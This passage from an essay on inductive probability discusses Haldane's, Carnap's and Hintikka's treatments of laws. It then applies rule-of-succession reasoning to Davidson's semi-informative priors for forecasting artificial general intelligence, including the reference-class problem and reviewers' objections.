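The mockery is effective, but it doesn't refute De Morgan. Bobek's number follows from the same assumptions as Laplace's, including ignorance of astronomy. De Morgan admitted that such results are "at variance with all our notions" and explained that our notions do not come from counting instances alone. We already believe, from wide experience, that uniform laws govern phenomena, so the first instance of a new kind counts for as much as many would without that belief.

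That explanation is good, but it undermines De Morgan's own position. Someone who believes that phenomena usually follow uniform laws already gives some probability to the hypothesis that a new phenomenon follows one, whereas the uniform prior assigns that hypothesis zero probability. De Morgan treated the background belief as something to add after the calculation, when he could have included it in the prior.

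### Haldane's rule

In his 1922 review of Keynes's *Treatise*, the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that repeated instances are of no use to a generalization without some initial probability from another source. Keynes had made the same point in *Pure Induction*, a chapter of the *Treatise*. He argued that past sunrises can support the claim that the sun will rise every morning for a million years, but only if the claim has some positive probability to begin with and the next sunrise would not be certain if the claim were false. If both conditions hold, the probability of the claim can rise towards certainty as distinct instances accumulate.

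Zabell credits Wrinch and Jeffreys with meeting this requirement in 1919 by placing point masses on the extreme success rates, 0 and 1. In that paper, however, they argued only that very high and very low proportions are more probable than middling ones, since similar things tend to occur together, and they allowed for any prior over the proportions. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* traces the separate prior probability for laws to their second paper, published in 1921.

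The 1919 paper described an extreme case in which we are sure that one of two laws holds without exception, so a single observation that contradicts one proves the other. Wrinch and Jeffreys gave the example of Einstein's and Silberstein's rival versions of general relativity. Under the uniform prior over an infinite series, by contrast, no number of observations raises a law's probability above zero.

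In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out an intermediate case. He gave the law that every trial succeeds a prior probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly over all success rates. A run of n successes is certain if the law is true and has probability 1/(n + 1), as in the urn, if it is false. Since the two hypotheses started with equal probabilities, the odds on the law after n successes are n + 1 to 1, and its posterior probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

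For the next trial we average over the two hypotheses. If the law is true, success is certain, and if it is false, Laplace's rule applies:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × 1 + 1/(n + 2) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) = (n + 1)(n + 3)/(n + 2)².

After ten successes, the law has a probability of 11/12, or 0.917, and the next trial succeeds with probability 143/144, or 0.993. Laplace's rule gives 0.917 for the next trial and nothing for the law. The probability of a failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)² under Haldane's assumptions and 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's, so it shrinks much faster. (Haldane's own printed formula contained a slip, which left a positive probability of failure even for someone certain of the law.)

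The difference is even larger for long runs. With Laplace's record of sunrises, Haldane's prior reduces the probability of any failure in the next 4,000 years from Zabell's 0.44 to about 1 in 4.1 million. In the urn of a million balls, the same prior gives the law a probability of 0.999 after a thousand black draws, and a larger urn hardly changes this.

Haldane's prior removes Broad's difficulty about numbers but not the one about fair samples. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Haldane's rule would put the probability that the conjecture is false at about one in two billion billion. But the numbers checked are the smallest ones, and a mathematician who suspects that exceptions occur only among enormous numbers has no reason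 to accept that figure.

A point mass at a success rate of 1 still allows exceptions if the rate means the long-run frequency of successes. For example, the share of whole numbers that are not prime tends to 1, yet there are infinitely many primes. To express a law, the positive probability must go to the sequence in which every trial succeeds.

### The size of the point mass

The result depends heavily on Haldane's choice of one half. If the prior odds on the law are d to 1 and the rest of the prior is uniform, the odds after n successes are d(n + 1) to 1. A law with a prior probability of one in a million therefore needs about a million successes to become as likely as not.

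| Prior probability of the law | Law after 10 successes | Law after 1,000 successes | Next trial after 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 1/100 | 0.100 | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.917 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.917 |

Zabell dismisses the classical objection because a law's probability rises with each confirming instance unless we were certain that the law was false. This is correct and a good reason not to assign a law a prior probability of zero, but it does not help us choose between the first three rows of the table.

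In the 1930s, Jeffreys proposed that when a question comes with no further information, the alternatives stated in it have equal prior probabilities. "Is every raven black?" has two answers, so the law gets a prior probability of one half. This is the principle of indifference again, and as in the British Isles example, the result depends on how we divide the alternatives. We might instead give a quarter each to "all" and "none" and keep one half for the uniform prior. After ten successes, the law would then have a probability of 0.846 instead of 0.917.

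Experience gives some guidance, though not towards one half. Keynes claimed that he could easily produce 10,000 theories that are always false for every one that is always true. His ratio suggests a large point mass at a success rate of 0. But a single success eliminates such a mass, so it matters only while every trial has failed, as with the hypothesis that a certain technology is impossible. Once we have seen a black raven, we need to compare the law with the hypothesis that only some ravens are black. Like the choice of λ, the weight we give the law in this comparison should vary with the subject and relies on earlier inductions. One half may be too low for the melting point of a pure chemical and is surely too high for the colour of crows.

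Broad had raised a deeper problem, and Smithson's rival hypothesis is a later version of it. Any number of hypotheses agree with a law up to the present and diverge from it afterwards, and past successes cannot favour the law over them. Haldane's calculation leaves these rivals out by assuming exchangeable trials. If they are included, the law needs a higher prior probability than all of them combined to end up more probable than not. Justifying that prior requires something like Franklin's preference for simple hypotheses.

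### Carnap's next instance and Hintikka's laws

Carnap's rules have the same difficulty as Laplace's. For any positive finite λ, the probability of one more success after j straight successes falls short of 1 by an amount roughly proportional to 1/j. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the product of these probabilities tends to zero. A smaller λ only slows the decline. With λ = 1 and two kinds of result, the law about the urn of a million balls has a probability of about 3 per cent after a thousand black draws, instead of the 0.1 per cent given by Laplace's rule, but a general law in an infinite universe still has probability zero.

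In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap replied that we do not need laws to be probable. An engineer who relies on a law of physics to build a bridge needs the law to hold for that bridge, not everywhere in the universe at all times. Carnap therefore proposed to judge a law by its "instance confirmation", the probability that the next instance will agree with it. For a law with many successes and no failures, this can be close to 1 even if the law has a probability of zero.

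This is a reasonable account of many practical decisions, but two features of it are hard to accept. First, we often need a law to hold many times, as when we build a bridge. If the bridge's material has passed 1,000 tests and must hold on 10,000 further occasions, Laplace's rule gives it only a 9 per cent chance of doing so, although it is 99.9 per cent likely to hold on the next. Second, a law can have high instance confirmation even after we have refuted it. If 999 ravens out of 1,000 were black and one was white, the instance confirmation of "all ravens are black" is still 0.998. Instance confirmation therefore measures whether a law is safe to rely on next time, not whether it is true.

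The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka instead changed the rules so that laws could have positive probability. In the system he developed from 1966, partly with Ilkka Niiniluoto, the probability of a given kind of result can depend on how many kinds have turned up so far, which Johnson's postulate had ruled out. This amounts to spreading the prior over hypotheses about which kinds exist.

Suppose that birds of some species might be black, white or green. There are seven possible sets of colours: three with one colour, three with two, and one with all three. If each set has a probability of 1/7 and all proportions within a set are equally probable, then after ten black birds the probability that all the birds are black is 0.84. If the eleventh is white, that law is refuted, but the weaker law that every bird is black or white now has a probability of 0.87. Under Carnap's rules with a positive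 finite λ, both laws would have a probability of zero in an infinite universe.

Zabell later showed a simpler way to give laws nonzero probability, which is to remove the part of Johnson's postulate that excludes them and extend his proof. Neither approach settles how probable laws should be. Hintikka's system has a second parameter, α, and choosing it is the same problem as choosing the size of Haldane's point mass. A larger α makes the prior favour a varied universe over a uniform one more strongly, and as α grows without limit the system becomes Carnap's.

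## Forecasting artificial general intelligence from years without success

The formulas used for sunrises, crows and balls from an urn, which all have a record of successes, also apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has only a record of failures. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into AI research each year, and that nobody had yet built AGI. This person would know about as much about AI as Price's newcomer knows about astronomy. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

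The field of AI research is usually dated to a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. From then to 2020 Davidson counted 64 yearly trials, all failures. Under Laplace's rule the next year succeeds with probability 1/66, and the probability that the next 16 years all fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 0.80.

The rule therefore gives AGI by 2036 a probability of about 20 per cent.

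Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. Anyone at the time could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. Jeffreys's prior for a success rate is only slightly better, since it gives 82 per cent for the first ten years. Updating on 64 years without success does not correct the mistake, because starting from a more reasonable probability for the first year also lowers the forecast for 2036.

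### The unit of time

The forecast for the first ten years also depends on how long a trial lasts. It is 83 per cent with two-year trials, 91 per cent with one-year trials, and 99 per cent with one-month trials. The uniform prior gives the first trial a probability of one half whatever its length, so dividing the decade into shorter trials raises the forecast. Keynes's British Isles example illustrates the same problem.

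Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the probability of no earthquake in the next ten years is 2/3. If a trial is a year, it is 11/21, or 0.52. With N trials to the decade it is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as N grows. In general, after T years without a success, the probability of none in the next t years approaches

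1/(1 + t/T).

Only the ratio of t to T matters, so we can measure both in months or in years. For AGI, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 16/64) = 0.8 that there is no success by 2036, so the chance of success by then is again 20 per cent.

The choice of unit therefore doesn't explain why the 2036 forecast is so high, because by 2020 the record was long enough that yearly trials gave 19.8 per cent and monthly trials 20.0 per cent. The optimism remains, and it is more extreme in the time-invariant rule. After any period of failure, that rule gives an even chance of success within another period of the same length. After one year of AI research, it would have given AGI an even chance of arriving in the second year. After one day, it would have given a near-certainty of success within ten years.

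Sevilla and Erdil first looked for a prior that does not depend on the unit of time, and arrived at one proportional to 1/rate, as Jeffreys had for positive quantities. But when there are no successes on record, this prior still has an infinite total after we update on the data, and their formula makes further failure certain. They avoid that result by adding one virtual success. They warn that the rule is then as aggressive as Laplace's, and a poor guide when we have reason to expect a long wait. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. We would not guess that it will stand for only about another month, because we know that most buildings last much longer.

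### A lower first-trial probability

Davidson kept the yearly trials but replaced the uniform prior with another beta prior. He described it by its first-trial probability, for which his central estimate was 1/300, and its number of virtual successes, which he set at 1. This amounts to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(300 + n). The probability of AGI by 2036, after 64 failures, is

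1 − 363/379 = 16/379, or about 4 per cent.

This prior also solves the problem of choosing a unit of time, provided that we set the first-trial probability to fit a judgement about a fixed period. A first-trial probability of 1/300 for a year implies a 25 per cent chance of AGI in the first century of research. Someone who counts in months needs a first-trial probability of about 1/3,600 to match that, and then gets the same 4 per cent for 2036.

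With enough data, any two beta priors lead to similar forecasts, but 64 failures are far from enough. The chance of success in the next year is 1/66 under Laplace's rule and 1/364 under the new prior, more than a fivefold difference. The two forecasts would come within a factor of two of each other only after 296 years of failure, in 2252.

The reason is that a run of failures hardly distinguishes one low success rate from another. If the yearly chance were 1/10, the probability of 64 failures in a row would be about 0.1 per cent, so the record almost rules that out. But the probability is 53 per cent if the yearly chance is 1/100 and 94 per cent if it is 1/1,000. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely has learned little about which is right. The forecast therefore still depends mainly on the first-trial probability:

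| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 100 years | Next year, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 1/3,064 | 0.5% |

Decades of failed attempts to build AGI count strongly against high forecasts, but they only weakly support the claim, which people sometimes make, that AGI is very unlikely to come soon. The table shows that a forecast of 1 per cent requires someone to have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

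The other choices in the prior matter less. The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the forecast, much as λ does in Carnap's rules, and halving it reduces the forecast from 4.2 per cent to 3.6. The starting date also matters less if each year is weighted by its technological progress. One could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. When Davidson applied this weighting, the years before 1956 amounted to only 139 trials, and the forecast was 3.1 per cent. Counting every year as a full trial would lower it to 0.2 per cent, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time.

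Measuring effort in something other than years makes a larger difference. Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast enough to produce many trials by 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8 and 15 per cent respectively. He then averaged the three approaches, intuitively giving each an initial weight of 30 per cent and reserving 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting these weights for the failures so far, he reached a central estimate of 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18. The rise from 4 to 8 per cent reflects expected growth in effort, not evidence that the effort was bringing AGI closer.

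### If AGI is impossible

Broad's objection to Laplace applies here too. "No year of research ever produces AGI" is a universal generalization, and the uniform prior gives it a probability of zero. So does the prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300, because the probability of n failures in a row, 299/(299 + n), tends to zero as n grows. On either prior, AGI is certain to arrive eventually if research continues forever. Anyone who thinks AGI may be impossible needs a prior with a point mass at a success rate of 0, as Haldane had placed one at a rate of 1.

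Suppose we put 10 per cent on "impossible" and spread the other 90 per cent uniformly. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures are certain. If it is possible, their probability is 1/65. The posterior probability that it is impossible is then

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/65), or 88 per cent.

If we use the 1/300 prior for the other 90 per cent, the probability of 64 failures is 299/363, or 0.82, so the probability that AGI is impossible rises only from 10 to 12 per cent.

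The initial doubt and the record are the same under both priors. Under the uniform prior, success should have come almost at once, so its absence is strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Including the point mass therefore reverses the order of the forecasts, giving AGI by 2036 a probability of 2.4 per cent under the uniform prior and 3.7 per cent under the supposedly more pessimistic one.

Davidson found the same effect when he assigned a 20 per cent probability to AGI being impossible. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowered his forecast from 7.9 to 5.9 per cent. With the higher value, 64 failures raised the probability that AGI is impossible from 20 to 67 per cent. He considered this a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. That seems right, since a few decades of failure are poor evidence that something difficult is impossible. The human brain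 also shows that general intelligence can exist, though not that a machine can have it.

### Which technologies are comparable?

The obvious source for the first-trial probability is the base rate in similar cases, but there are many ways to choose those cases. This is the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in 1866. An insurer estimating the chance that a 20-year-old nurse will crash her car this year can look up the rate for 20-year-olds, for nurses, or for drivers in her town, and the rates will differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but "20-year-olds in her town" and "20-year-old nurses" may both have reliable statistics, and neither is narrower than the other. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem also affects accounts that don't define probability as frequency,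 unless they give no guidance about what to believe.

For AGI, the narrowest class contains nothing but AGI. Davidson therefore used four broad classes and gave most weight to the first:

| Reference class | Basis for the estimate | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Time that past advances took | 1/50 (optimistic) or 1/300 (conservative), and above 1/3,000 |
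| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | A higher figure would predict too many breakthroughs per decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history, allowing for the changing pace of progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Share of open conjectures resolved each year | About 1/170 |

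He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the method, also stresses how much the choice of classes affects the result. (It mistakenly gives the preferred first-trial probability as 4 per cent, which is the forecast for 2036.)

The evidence for the first class comes from *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report. It lists scientific and technological advances, such as the step from the first aeroplanes to the Moon landing. The listed advances took 78 years on average, which at face value suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. The supplement reduces this to 1/300 because the list leaves out projects that failed and because AGI may be unusually hard.

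The correction goes in the right direction, but the list doesn't determine its size. A reduction from 1/100 to 1/1,000 would be just as easy to defend, and would lower the forecast for 2036 to 1.5 per cent. Some of the examples also measure something other than how long an invention took to arrive, which is the question for AGI. The entry for steam power measures how long an existing invention took to spread, from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80 per cent of power in the United States.

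Reviewers of the report proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. Only the last has clearly been achieved, so using this class would give a much lower probability. Davidson could reply that no serious scientific field was working on most of these. That difference is relevant, but anyone who decides that it matters more than the similarities is choosing a reference class.

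Hájek and another philosopher, Jeremy Strasser, reviewed the report and linked the number of virtual successes to the choice of reference class. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, we could be confident of the yearly success rate and use many virtual successes. But the possible classes imply different rates, and their members vary greatly in difficulty, so we should use few.

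### Objections to the model

Research is not much like drawing balls from an urn. If AGI requires several advances, each building on the last, then the years are not exchangeable, because AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957 but could have arrived some decades later. In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson discussed at length the objection that AI research is not a series of independent trials.

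As part of his answer, he calculated the forecast if AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25 per cent and assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and to 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because requiring more achievements made success less likely in the early years and more likely later.

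This answers the objection only for someone who has no idea how much remains to be done, because information about the remaining steps can matter more than the whole record of failures. Suppose we know that two steps are still missing after 64 years, and we apply Laplace's rule to each separately. The chance of completing both by 2036 is then 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent. With three missing, it is 0.8 per cent.

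When the explanation of the method appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a commenter objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone of its probability. Davidson's report addresses this objection by dropping the trials and treating the beta prior as a way of assigning a probability to each possible date. He argued that any other reasonable distribution based on the same judgements about difficulty would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. He admitted that the argument was not conclusive, and it leaves those judgements as uncertain as before.

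The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he would not bet money on its conclusions. He objected mainly to summing up the uncertainty in one number. A coin we know to be fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a probability of one half for heads, though we may want to act differently in the two cases. He preferred to keep a set of priors, each with its own weight, and to choose the action that limits our possible regret.

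Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version, and gave an example in which the difference matters. Suppose that one of five equally weighted priors implies AGI is near and the other four imply it is far. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, so someone who maximizes expected value will not invest. But investing can leave us at most 1 worse off than not investing, whereas not investing can leave us 2 worse off than investing, so someone who minimizes the greatest possible regret will invest. Halpern's proposal therefore changes what we should do with a forecast, but someone must still choose the priors and weights.

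The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions clearly at the start with those that scatter them through the text. The published report has a table of its main inputs near the beginning, and readers can enter their own values in an online tool.

### What the count leaves out

Davidson warned, as Laplace had with the sunrise, that his figures left out other knowledge. His method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, and he advised people who trust such evidence to rely less on his figures. Where we can measure progress towards a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip, he thought it better to extrapolate from those measurements.

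In 2021 Davidson thought that this omission made his near-term forecasts too high. He said AI was not close to matching people at writing a novel, running a company or conducting scientific research. AI systems have since proved new theorems and taken on a growing share of research, so the omitted evidence now points towards an earlier date. But until AGI arrives, counting years without success can only lower the forecast. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not appeared by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate falls from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent, and the drop would be the same if AI had made no progress in those five years.
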